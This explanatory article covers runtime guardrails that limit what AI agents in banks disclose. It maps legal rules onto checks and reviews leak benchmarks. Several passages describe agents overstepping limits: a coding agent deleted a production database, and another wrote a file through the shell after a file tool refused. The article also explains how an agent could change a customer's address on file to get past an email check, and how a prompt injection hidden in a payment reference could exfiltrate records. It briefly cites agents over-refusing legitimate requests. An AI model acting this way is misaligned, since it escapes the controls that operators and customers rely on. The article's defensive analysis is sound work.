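# Hard limits on what AI agents may disclose or say: building and judging runtime output constraints in finance and other data-sensitive work

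## What a hard output constraint is

A hard output constraint is a limit on what an AI agent may disclose or say that separate software enforces, whatever the agent's model generates. The software checks a message or action before it takes effect and can block it, mask part of it, or reroute it, for instance to a human reviewer. Banks, insurers and hospitals need such limits once they let an agent read people's records and write to the outside world, because law, contracts and their own policies forbid some disclosures outright. A soft constraint, by contrast, is typically an instruction to the model not to disclose something.

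### The agent loop, at a bank

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it has finished a task. A tool call is a structured request from the agent to other software, such as a database query or an instruction to send an email. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into retrieval tools, which fetch information, and execution tools, which change something.

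In an invented example, a retail bank runs a customer-service agent that can look up accounts, answer customers in chat and send email. A logged-in customer asks why a card payment failed on Tuesday and wants the explanation by email too. The bank's program, which is the ordinary code around the model, sends the model the bank's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message and a description of the tools. The model generates a tool call for the customer's account record. The program runs the query and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The record contains the failed payment and the reason for it, but also the full card number, the balance, the home address and some staff notes. The model then generates a second tool call, with a recipient, a subject line and a body, and the program sends the email. Finally, the model generates the chat reply, which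 contains no further tool call, so the loop ends.

The model never touches the database or the mail server. It produces text and the program acts on that text, so a check can always run after the email is drafted and before anyone receives it. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) builds an architecture on this gap by treating every model output as a proposal, which outside software must approve against the true state of the system before anything happens. The loop also creates a disclosure risk, because the model read the entire record to answer one narrow question, and anything it has read can appear in anything it writes.

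### Three kinds of limit

A disclosure limit is a rule on how much of a fact the agent may tell a given party, or in what form. At the bank, the agent may give a customer the last four digits of their card number but never the whole number. The rule restricts the form of the number, even though a customer holding the card can already read it, because full card numbers should not be left in chat logs and inboxes.

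A data exposure boundary is a line between systems, users or organisations that certain data may not cross. The bank's boundary allows account data to be emailed only to the address on that customer's file. Whether an email stating a balance is a breach depends on who receives it, so a check that reads only the body cannot enforce this limit. The check also needs the recipient's address and the identity of the customer whose data the body contains.

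Prohibited content means statements the agent may not make to anyone. For example, the bank's agent may not promise investment returns. Such a promise need not contain private data, a number or a telltale word.

Real limits of these kinds come from privacy law, card-industry contracts and rules on selling financial products. Most need more precise wording before software can test them.

### An instruction or a check

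The easiest way to impose the card-number limit is to tell the model in the system prompt never to reveal a full card number, but the model may not follow that instruction. The alternative is a guardrail, which is any check outside the model that inspects its input or output and can intervene. Here, the guardrail could be a short program that scans every chat reply and email for digit strings that look like card numbers and replaces all but the last four digits with asterisks. The model cannot skip this program because it runs after the model has finished writing.

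Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls the first method "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for a real incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

Experiments give some idea of how often instructions fail. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) placed an agent in simulated business systems with working databases and tools, then sent it requests that pushed it toward a forbidden call, such as a transfer above a set limit. When the prompt left out the policy, the agent had not been told the rules and made forbidden calls in over 98% of these episodes. With the policy in the prompt, the figure fell to between 13% and 15%, and the agent also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. The failure rate in daily traffic would presumably be lower, because most bank customers never make requests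 that test a rule like this. The drop is large enough to justify putting the policy in the prompt even when a check is in place, because fewer bad drafts then reach the check.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that more violations remained after rules were added to the prompt. Human reviewers counted violations in 286 of 300 risky cases (95.3%) without the rules and in 122 (40.7%) with them. Part of the failure came from missing information, because the experiment withheld facts the agent needed to apply the rules. The bank's agent has the same problem if nothing in its context shows whose address it is about to write to, but software outside the agent can look that up.

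Such failures are easy to miss. In the airline customer-service tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), 78% of the observed failures were silent, meaning the transcript looked clean but the database ended up wrong.

Rewording the instruction will not make it reliable, mainly because of prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. Anyone can send a bank customer one cent and write a payment reference, which then appears in the account record. If the reference contains an instruction to email the full record to an outside address, the model may do so the next time it looks up the account. Kim and colleagues class this as indirect injection, because the attacker never talks to the agent; in direct injection the attacker gets text into the user's own message. Models are vulnerable because they receive the system prompt, the customer's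 question and the payment reference as one run of text. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that, with no inherent distinction between data and instructions, the problem may never go away entirely. The NCSC itself calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the risk and the impact instead of hoping for a fix. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's statement that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which makes them harder to spot as suspicious strings. The program that masks card numbers does not have this weakness, because it matches digits and follows no instructions in the text it scans.

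### What makes a check trustworthy

A check can sit outside the model and still be unreliable. The standard test for reliability dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and worried that an authorized user might be malicious. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed building on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough that people can analyze and test it and be sure the analysis and tests are complete.

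One of the report's cases shows how the requirements work together. The Honeywell 635 computer had hardware that confined each user's program to its own memory. But when a program needed input or output, it called on the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III itself counted as the check, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of a control in the current catalogue of the US standards agency NIST, repeats the three requirements almost word for word.

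Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, applied these three criteria to defences for agents. Rules in a system prompt fail all three because the model may not follow them, injected text can override them, and nobody can verify in advance how a neural network will respond. Checks outside the model can pass, but being outside the model does not guarantee it.

For the bank, "always invoked" means that the card-number mask runs on emails as well as chat replies, and on any route the bank adds later. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a coding agent got around a check that covered only one route. The file tool of Google's Gemini CLI refused to write outside the project folder, but its shell tool, which runs arbitrary commands, had no such check. In all five runs with a live model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused.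 Five runs is a small number, but the agent did this while trying to finish its task, without anyone attacking it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and find that a gateway in front of web-based tool servers is certain to check only one of them. Their runs covered four of the 15 paths, so most of that result rests on analysis rather than testing, and a bank agent with no shell has fewer paths.

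An agent can tamper with a check without rewriting its code, by changing the data the check relies on. The bank's email boundary, for example, compares the recipient with the address on the customer's file. If the bank later gives the agent a tool for updating contact details, the agent can change the address on file, send the record to the new address, and pass the check every time.

Size is the easiest requirement to meet when the rule is simple. The card mask might be a few dozen lines, and a tester can work through its cases. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a more ambitious proxy that aims to meet all three requirements. It runs as a separate process between the agent and its tools. Every tool call passes through a single function, and four layers of fixed rules each pass or deny the call. ARM is always invoked only if the deployment offers no other path to the tools. Testing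 ARM itself can't confirm this, because it depends on the operator's network.

### Hard block, uncertain trigger

Anderson's monitor dealt with questions that have a definite answer, such as whether a given user may read a given file, which can be looked up in a table. But whether a sentence promises an investment return depends on its meaning, and people will disagree about borderline cases.

A hard constraint can be triggered by an exact check or a classifier. An exact check applies fixed rules and always gives the same result for the same input, as the card mask does. A classifier is a trained model that estimates whether a text breaks a rule, and it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the bank's classifier gives a draft reply a score of 0.91 for promising returns, and the program blocks everything above 0.8. The block is hard because nothing the agent's model writes can release the reply, but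 the trigger is probabilistic. If the model had phrased the same promise more gently, the score might have been 0.6, and the customer would have received it.

A "hard" guardrail can mean either a limit that sits outside the model or one whose verdict is certain. Baracaldo uses the second sense, in which a guardrail that depends on a trained model is soft wherever it sits. Either sense is workable, but much of the confusion about hard guardrails comes from mixing the two, as when a vendor offers a hard block in the first sense and the buyer concludes that no violation can get through.

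Shang and colleagues measured this gap using a separately trained guard model that could stop any tool call outright. Forbidden calls still went through in about 8% of the episodes designed to provoke them, and the guard blocked legitimate calls in roughly 6% to 7.5% of the harmless episodes. This is clearly better than relying on the policy in the prompt alone, but it is a poor guarantee against someone persistent. At 8% per attempt, ten independent attempts have a 57% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.92¹⁰).

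It also does not help much here to fail closed, which means blocking the output when a check breaks or cannot reach a verdict. Li and colleagues fed two model-based monitors five kinds of broken reply, from malformed text to a dropped connection, and both monitors blocked the action in all five cases. But failing closed does not stop a violation that a classifier wrongly scores as harmless, because the classifier has still reached a verdict. Both monitors also read text that the agent had written, so injected instructions could reach them through that text, although Li and colleagues did not try such an attack.

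Exact checks have a similar problem. The card mask reliably catches only the pattern in its code. If it looks for sixteen digits and the model spells the number out in words, the mask will let it through every time.

### Where guardrails came from

Guardrails for agents developed from two older kinds of filter. The first is data loss prevention software, which companies have used since the 2000s to scan employees' outgoing email and uploads for card numbers, identity numbers and confidential documents, and to block or quarantine what it finds. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* still includes a content-only version among the defences it compares. The second is content moderation on online platforms, which relied on lists of forbidden words and then on classifiers for what lists could not capture. Baracaldo considers a list adequate for a concrete rule and a classifier adequate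 for a fuzzy one, such as preventing hateful speech, and sees cases for using them together.

In 2023, as companies put chatbots in front of customers, developers packaged these methods for language models. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails provided a dedicated language for specifying checks on a model's input, output and actions. Meta's Llama Guard classified messages using a fixed list of safety categories. Most of this work targeted harmful or adversarial content, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) treats adherence to a company's own policy as a different problem. The bank example supports this distinction, because a reply that gives one customer another's balance can be polite and contain nothing a hate-speech filter would flag.

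In 2025 and 2026, the focus of runtime controls shifted from agents' conversations to their actions. AgentSpec lets an operator write rules with a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step, which run while the agent works. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit applies fixed policies to every tool call that passes through its gateway. He and Yu measured a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds in their own prototype, so speed does not seem to be the obstacle. Coverage is the weaker point. Gateways were the largest group among the deployed systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified, and they found only one control that enforces policy in the operating system's kernel. A control in the kernel could in principle observe almost every action an agent takes, but only as file paths and network endpoints, without showing which tool call or conversation led to them.

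## Turning financial and privacy rules into testable limits

A check can enforce a rule only if someone has written it precisely enough for software to apply, and few legal rules are that precise. The card industry's limit on displayed digits is nearly precise enough, while the ban on misleading investors probably never will be. For most of the rules in between, a compliance officer and an engineer have to agree on a narrower limit that software can test, and accept that it will sometimes block things the law would allow.

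### Six questions to ask of a rule

Bank policies contain sentences like "Customer balances are confidential," which no program can test. Such a rule becomes more precise when it specifies what information or statement it covers, in what form the agent may give it, to whom, for what purpose, after which steps, and how often.

The invented bank might answer that the rule covers the current balance of any account, and that the agent may state it in full, as often as the account holder likes, but only to answer the holder's own question after the holder has logged in. The limit then becomes that the agent may release a balance only if the account belongs to the customer logged in to this session, and only into that session's chat or to the email address on that customer's file. Software can check this if it has the account number, the logged-in customer's identity and the message's destination.

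Most of the answers add an input of this sort, so it is worth recording next to each limit which system supplies the input.

A limit also needs examples with agreed verdicts, including awkward ones. The agent may give the balance to a joint account holder who asks for it, but not to the holder's accountant writing from an outside address. A harder case is a customer who asks the agent to assure a landlord that a rent of $900 is affordable. If the agent drafts an email saying the customer can "easily" afford it, the email doesn't state the balance, but the landlord can infer something about it. The limit is unfinished if two people in the compliance department disagree about whether the agent may send that email.

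The answers also sort rules into four types, according to what a check needs to know:

- **Form rules:** the characters in the output settle the matter.
- **Recipient rules:** the check also needs facts about the exchange, mainly who will receive the output, and sometimes why they want it or which steps came first.
- **Meaning rules:** the verdict turns on what a reader would understand from the words.
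- **Cumulative rules:** the limit applies to what several outputs add up to, even if each is acceptable alone.

One law can contain rules of several types. A firm can often move a rule from a harder type to an easier one by making it stricter, as the card standard shows.

### Card digits: a rule about form

The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), from the industry's standards council, PCI SSC, is not a law, but the card brands contractually require firms that handle card data to follow it. It allows a display to show at most the last four digits of the card number and the bank identification number (BIN), the first six or eight digits, which identify the issuer. Only personnel with a legitimate business need may see more.

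If a sixteen-digit card number has an eight-digit BIN, a display at this limit hides only four digits. Those digits have 10,000 possible combinations, but only 1,000 form a valid card number, because the last digit is a checksum of the others. The invented bank limits the display to the last four digits, which hides twelve and fits the council's advice to show no more digits than the task needs.

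So far this is a rule about form, but its exceptions depend on the recipient. PCI SSC's *Can the full payment card number be displayed within a browser window?* accepts that customers may need to see the full card number (the primary account number, or PAN) to check what they have typed. PCI SSC's *Do PANs need to be masked on cardholder statements sent by issuers* exempts the account statements banks send their own cardholders, though it still recommends masking. A bank might conclude from these exceptions that its agent may show customers their own numbers.

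Two other requirements in the standard make that a bad idea. Anyone who sends a full card number by email, instant message, text message or chat must protect it with strong encryption, even if the customer asked for the number. A firm must also make card numbers unreadable wherever it stores them, including in logs. The bank could probably encrypt the chat on its own website, but it would also have to make the card number unreadable in the saved transcript. It is simpler for the bank to give up the exceptions and let the agent show nobody more than the last four digits. The limit is then a pure form rule, which an exact check can decide. A customer who needs the whole number can find it on the card or in the banking app.

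Masking a number in the agent's reply does not protect stored copies of it. The standard distinguishes masking, which hides digits on display while the system still holds them, from truncation, which removes them permanently. If the bank's log records the agent's draft before masking, or the database result the model read, the log contains the full number. PCI SSC's *AI Principles* recommends filtering what AI systems produce, but focuses mainly on limiting the sensitive data they receive. It suggests giving them truncated numbers or payment tokens (stand-in values) when the task does not need the real number. The document is mostly guidance, and its only "must" is that AI systems comply with the council's existing standards.

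The wording of PCI DSS may change. *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Malone, 2026) reports that the PCI Security Standards Council invited comments on the current version in June and July 2026. A bank should therefore store the version and requirement number with each limit, so that it can find the limits a new edition affects.

### Inside information and customer data: rules about the recipient

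Material non-public information is information about a company or its securities that the market does not have and that would matter to investors. US courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Trading on such information, or passing it to someone who trades on it, can be a crime. The Securities Exchange Act requires brokers to maintain and enforce written policies to prevent misuse of this information.

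No program can reliably apply the reasonable-investor test to each sentence an agent writes, but a firm can have people apply it in advance. Suppose an investment bank is advising on a takeover. Its compliance staff label everything in the deal folder as inside information and keep a list of the people working on the deal. The limit is then that nothing derived from a labelled document may go to anyone who is not on the list. The agent could tell a member of the deal team "The offer goes out on Thursday", but not a trader outside the team. This limit is too broad, because the folder will also contain material that isn't inside information, such as public annual reports. But software can test it, provided the label carries over to whatever the agent writes using the information.

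The "after which steps" question matters here too, because the information stops being secret once the company announces the deal. If the label stays on after that, the agent will refuse to discuss a public takeover, which is annoying, but removing the label even a day early could be a crime. It should therefore stay until a named person removes it.

More facts may also now be worth protecting. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, describes options that pay $1 if a company's reported figure, such as quarterly revenue, meets a threshold. Someone who knows the revenue figure early could trade on it without having to guess how the share price will react.

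Regulation S-P, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission applies to brokers, investment advisers and funds, restricts the sharing of customers' non-public personal information with unaffiliated third parties. The firm must generally first give customers notice and a chance to opt out, with exceptions such as sharing that a transaction requires. Banks have similar duties under the statute that the regulation implements. Testing an agent's message against this rule requires the recipient, the recipient's relationship to the firm, the purpose of the sharing and the customer's opt-out status. All of these can be stored in tables, and the text of the message helps mainly to identify whose data it contains.

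The regulation's Rule 30 also requires written policies on administrative, technical and physical safeguards, according to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*. An output check could be one of the technical safeguards, but it cannot satisfy the rule by itself. Amendments from 2024 add a duty to notify people after unauthorized access to their sensitive information, generally within 30 days. A single misdirected email from an agent could trigger that duty.

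Purpose matters most under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its data minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. In the failed-payment example, the home address was irrelevant to the customer's question, but it would have been necessary if the customer had asked where the bank was sending a replacement card.

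Deciding which data is "necessary" takes judgement, but the bank can make that judgement once for each kind of task instead of once for each message. It lists the fields each task needs, and software allows only those fields. The list should govern the database query as well as the reply, because reading data already counts as processing under the GDPR, and a filter on the reply comes too late for fields the model has read without needing them. The task label must come from a source the model cannot influence, such as the menu option the customer chose. If the model chooses the label, a prompt injection can make it pick the task with the longest list of fields.

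### Secret reports and sales talk: rules about meaning

US banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, usually within 30 days of detecting them. The eCFR rule *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* bars banks and their directors, officers, employees and agents from disclosing a suspicious activity report (SAR) "or any information that would reveal the existence of a SAR". "Agent" here means a person or firm acting for the bank, but the ban also covers the bank itself, so it applies whether an employee or a program wrote the message.

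Under the rule, a bank may disclose the transactions and documents behind a suspicious activity report, provided that nobody involved learns of the report. Five US agencies restated this in September 2026 in NCUA's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), because bank staff were unsure what they could tell customers. The statement changed no legal requirement. According to Banking Dive's summary, banks can discuss suspicious transactions and the possible closure of an account, as long as they do not disclose that they have filed a report or plan to file one.

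An agent may therefore say "We stopped this transfer because it looked like fraud" or "We may have to close your account", but not "We have passed this to the authorities." It probably also may not say "Our financial-crime team has finished its paperwork on your transfer", although that sentence contains none of the words a filter would look for. Banning every mention of fraud would catch more of the forbidden sentences but would also block conversations that the agencies want banks to have. Refusing to answer can also reveal a report if the agent refuses only customers who are the subject of one.

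The rule also requires a bank that receives a request for a SAR to decline, cite the regulation and notify FinCEN of the request and the bank's response. Read literally, this might apply when a customer types "Have you reported me?" into a chat window. The bank's lawyers need to decide whether it does before launch, and until they do, the program should send such messages to a person.

In the UK, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes "tipping off" an offence for people in regulated businesses. They may not reveal that someone has made a report, or that an investigation is under way or under consideration, if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. Unlike the US ban, the offence covers investigations as well as reports, and it requires likely prejudice. Software cannot judge prejudice, so a bank working in both countries would do best to drop that condition and combine the rest.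 The agent then may not reveal to a customer or any other outsider that a report or investigation exists or is planned. This is still a rule about meaning. The bank can make violations much rarer by never giving the agent information about whether a report exists, though the model could still produce a guess that one does.

The rules on selling investments raise a different difficulty, because the same sentence can be acceptable for one product and prohibited for another. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms, including those that banks own. Its Rule 2210 requires a firm's communications to be fair and balanced and prohibits "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" statements. "You will earn 4% over the next year" can be a plain statement of the terms of a fixed-rate deposit, but for a bond fund it promises a return that nobody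 can guarantee. A check therefore has to identify the product under discussion, which may have been named several messages earlier.

Some misleading statements are accurate word for word. "Six of our seven funds beat the market last year" would mislead if the seventh held nearly all the customers' money. A classifier that reads only the text cannot detect this because the sentence doesn't show how much money each fund held.

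A firm can still write separate checks for the parts of the rule that are exact. It might allow performance figures only inside approved wording filled in from a database, and block phrases such as "guaranteed return" whenever the product is a fund. A classifier then checks the remaining free text, and it has less to check if the agent improvises less about products. Bloomberg's risk taxonomy for finance is a starting point for the classifier's categories.

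### Rules about what answers add up to

The card standard also contains a cumulative rule. A firm may store a card number as a hash, a scrambled value that anyone can compute from the number but nobody can reverse, and may also store a truncated version. If the BIN and last four digits of a sixteen-digit number are visible, as few as 1,000 candidates remain. Someone who also has an ordinary hash of the number can hash each candidate on a laptop and find the match in a fraction of a second. PCI SSC therefore requires controls that prevent anyone from correlating the two versions, and since 31 March 2025 it has also required hashes to use a secret key. An agent could undo this separation by quoting a hash as a "reference number" in one reply and the visible digits in another. A check applied to one reply at a time would not catch this.

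Rule 2210 has a simpler cumulative threshold. A written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, which generally needs approval from a qualified supervisor before use. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which is supervised more lightly. If a brokerage's agent gives nearly the same product answer to many customers, the 26th within 30 days could make that answer a retail communication that no supervisor has approved. It is unclear how alike two generated answers must be to count as one message, so a firm would be safer getting its standard answers approved in advance.

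A series of permitted totals and averages may also reveal one person's figure when combined. In all these cases the check needs a record of earlier outputs, and someone has to decide how far back that record goes and whether it covers one customer, one session or everyone who might share the answers they received.

### The rules sorted

The table shows each rule's type after the firm has narrowed the rule as described above. Where the original rule was harder to test, the check depends on people having labelled or listed items properly.

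| Rule | Type | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Card digits in chat and email | Form | Exact mask on every channel; truncated numbers in the data the agent reads |
| Material non-public information | Recipient, once staff have labelled the data | Compare the recipient with the deal list; carry labels from source to output |
| Sharing customer data under Regulation S-P | Recipient | Look up the recipient, the purpose and the opt-out status |
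| Data minimisation under the GDPR | Recipient, with the purpose deciding | List of permitted fields for each task, applied to queries as well as replies |
| Existence of a SAR; UK tipping off | Meaning | Withhold report status from the agent; approved wording; classifier; human review |
| Promissory or misleading statements under Rule 2210 | Meaning | Approved wording for figures; classifier for free text; human review of doubtful cases |
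| Hashed and truncated versions of one card number | Cumulative | Keyed hashes; keep one version out of the agent's reach |
| The 25-investor threshold in Rule 2210 | Cumulative | Count recipients of similar messages over 30 days; approve standard answers first |

The types also differ in how much error a firm can tolerate. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a "reasonably designed" supervisory system, so a brokerage can defend a classifier with a known miss rate if the rest of its supervision is sound. A misleading message that gets through still breaches Rule 2210, however. The SAR ban has no similar allowance, so firms have good reason to rely on withholding the information and treat the classifier as a backstop.

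### What supervisors have told firms about agents

Financial supervisors have mostly applied existing rules to agents and added advice. FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, published on 9 December 2025, was the first edition to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's chapter *GenAI* describes FINRA's rules as technologically neutral, so they apply to a message whatever tool produced it. One risk it lists is that agents working with sensitive data may unintentionally disclose or misuse it.

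The chapter then says firms "may wish to consider" how to monitor an agent's access and data handling, where to put human review, how to track actions, and how to set up guardrails that restrict behaviour. It does not specify what a guardrail must catch or how often it may fail. In the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, the FINRA executive who co-leads its work on generative AI, adds a disclaimer that these observations create no new legal or regulatory requirements. A vendor that advertises "FINRA-compliant guardrails" based on this guidance is therefore claiming to meet a standard that the guidance does not set.

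The 2027 edition, published on 7 December 2026, is more concrete. As Almazora reports, FINRA suggests narrow system access for agents, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. The last suggestion would stop an agent from changing the address on file to get past the bank's email check. It would also rule out many jobs that firms want customer-service agents to do, such as updating contact details. These are still suggestions, but more firms now have reason to read them, because 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. The figure covers all generative AI tools, so the share running agents is presumably smaller.

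Supervisors elsewhere have taken a similar approach. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk that explicitly include agents. Financial institutions would list their AI uses, assess the risk of each, and match their controls to that risk. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan special rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, such as its duty on firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Board, which coordinates national authorities but does not supervise banks itself, called on financial institutions to create safeguards against AI-related risks. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that by October banking regulators in the US and Europe were scrutinising banks' use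 of agents.

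## Mapping every route by which an agent can disclose data

To enforce a limit on card numbers, the bank has to know every place where its agent could write one. For a chatbot that only answered questions, the chat reply was nearly the only such place. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy research, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) argue that agents have removed this single enforcement point. An agent reads many sources, passes data through queries and tool calls before it answers, keeps some of it for later sessions, and often has wider permissions than its task needs.

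In the failed-payment example, the program sends the email before the model writes its chat reply. A check on the final reply would therefore run on a harmless "I've emailed you the details" after the full card number had reached someone's inbox.

### The bank agent's output channels

An output channel is any route by which information leaves the agent. The map below assumes the bank has extended its agent to remember customers between sessions, write letters as PDF files, query an outside fraud-scoring service and hand card disputes to a second agent.

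| Output channel | What can leave by it | Who might read it | Where a check can sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | Anything the model has read | Whoever is using the customer's session | Between the model and the chat window |
| Links and images in a reply | Data written into a web address | Whoever runs the server at that address | Before the chat window displays the reply |
| Email | Body, subject line, attachments | Whoever owns the address, right or wrong | Between the model and the mail server |
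| Other tool calls | Search terms, account numbers, pasted records | The tool's operator, who may be another company | In the program that runs the tools |
| Messages to the disputes agent | The conversation and the full account record | The second agent, and anyone it writes to | In the code that passes the message on |
| Memory | Facts about the customer | Later sessions, possibly another customer's | When the agent writes to memory, and again when it reads |
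| Logs | Unmasked drafts, database results, the model's reasoning | Staff, and any company that hosts the logs | Before the logging software saves an entry |
| Files | Letters, spreadsheets, hidden fields | Anyone who can open the folder | Before the program saves or shares the file |

Some of these routes are easy to overlook. A call that only looks something up also sends its search terms to whoever runs the tool. Error messages can disclose the names of tables and columns, as Lahjouji and Colaco point out, so a customer who sees an error mentioning a column called "fraud_watchlist" learns that the bank keeps one. If the guardrail logs the text it blocks, that log holds the bank's most sensitive outputs.

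Ready-made guardrails often cover fewer of these routes than buyers might assume. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in its documentation that its personal-data filter does not evaluate the arguments of tool calls or the results that tools return. At the bank, this filter could mask a home address in the chat reply but not in the call that sends the email. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, output guardrails run only on the agent that produces the final output. The toolkit has separate guardrails for tools, but OpenAI says these do not apply to handoffs between agents or to built-in tools such as the shell. The bank would have to write its own check for messages to the disputes agent.

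### How much leaks outside the reply

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared leaks in agents' final outputs with leaks in their internal channels. Its 1,000 tasks were split evenly between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task included a set of private fields, typically 29, and the agent needed about three of them. Any other field that appeared in a channel counted as a leak. Five models attempted each task both as a single agent and as a pair, in which a coordinating agent delegated work to a second.

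The benchmark can record seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs and files. The main results cover three of these channels across 4,979 pairs of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues used a smaller sample of 100 tasks per model for tool arguments and logs.

| Channel | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, one agent | 43.2% |
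| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of these three channels, two agents | 68.9% |
| Tool arguments (smaller sample) | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |

Logs leaked data more often than tool arguments did, partly because they contained the model's reasoning. Splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final output but increased the number of runs with a leak in any channel.

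In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the final output was clean but the messages or the memory leaked. Since 68.9% of the runs leaked, an audit of only the final outputs would have missed 61% of the leaking runs (41.7 ÷ 68.9). El Yagoubi and colleagues call 41.7% the share of violations that such an audit misses, but it is a share of all runs, including those that did not leak.

Half the tasks involved no attacker. Messages between agents leaked data in 69.3% of those tasks, compared with 66.3% under the strongest attacks, so attacks do not explain these figures.

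In a separate test without attackers, filtering only the final output cut leaks there from 48% to 1%, but internal channels still leaked in 31% of runs, the same rate as before. When El Yagoubi and colleagues applied similar filtering to internal messages and memory in 120 other tasks, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The agents also completed fewer tasks, 73.9% instead of 78.6%, mostly because the filtering blocked some data they needed. That drop seems tolerable for a bank, though it should be smaller with a filter that takes into account what each agent needs.

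However, applying a check to a new channel does not make it better at detecting leaks. In 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified, the model had paraphrased the private fact, so a search for fixed patterns would miss it.

All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may well leak less. The share of runs in which their messages leaked data ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. The definition of a leak is also strict. It counts a needless field passed between two agents in the same company, even though that field may never reach an outsider.

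### Which internal flows break a rule

El Yagoubi and colleagues separate breaking a data-minimisation rule, raising the risk of a later breach, and an actual breach, in which data reaches someone unauthorised. Their benchmark mostly measures broken minimisation rules. They regard the precise legal status of messages between agents as an open question, so a firm needs its lawyers' view on each flow. The rules from the previous section still settle a good deal:

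- **GDPR:** Minimisation applies inside the bank too, so giving the disputes agent a home address it doesn't need can break the rule.
- **Card standard:** A readable full card number saved in a log or in the agent's memory is a violation even if nobody reads it.
- **Inside information:** A message from the deal team's agent to the trading desk's agent stays within the company but crosses the very boundary that the limit protects.
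- **Regulation S-P:** The sharing rule does not restrict messages between the bank's own agents, but it does cover the outside fraud-scoring service unless an exception applies.

Hospitals face a similar question under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, which limits many uses and disclosures of patient data to the minimum necessary. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that, on a strict reading, messages between agents could count as disclosures if they contain patient data.

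Other internal flows only raise the risk of a leak. Suppose the GDPR does not apply, and the bank's agent passes a customer's phone number to a second agent that is already allowed to read the same record. This probably breaks no rule, but it creates another copy that a prompt injection or a badly configured log could expose. A bank with limited time should first cover the flows that are themselves violations.

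### Ordinary tasks without an attacker

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested what three unnamed agents disclose during routine office work (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The 12 tasks included scheduling a meeting, answering a delivery query and writing a public help page. Each institute built its own test system and ran each agent ten times on each task, with a separate model playing the user.

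The tasks covered five types of risk:

- **Data awareness:** failing to recognise sensitive data, such as a password.
- **Audience awareness:** sending data to the wrong people.
- **Policy compliance:** breaking an explicit rule on handling data.
- **Data minimisation:** retrieving or passing on more than the task needs.
- **Access boundaries:** opening systems or records outside the task.

The model that played the user also scored each run, under separate instructions. It answered narrow yes-or-no questions about correctness and safety, such as whether any email contained an API key (a password for software). It checked the tool call that sent the email instead of relying on the agent's description. If an agent never sent the email, the question counted as not applicable, so the agent got no credit for avoiding a leak. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with 95.6% of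 the model's verdicts in Korea's runs and 99.3% in Singapore's.

The two institutes' tables together show that agents met every correctness and safety criterion in 189 of 703 completed runs, or 27%. The share ranged from 15% to 58%, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the test system. Agents broke at least one safety criterion in 42% of the runs where safety could be scored. They met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria, so most runs went wrong in only a few places.

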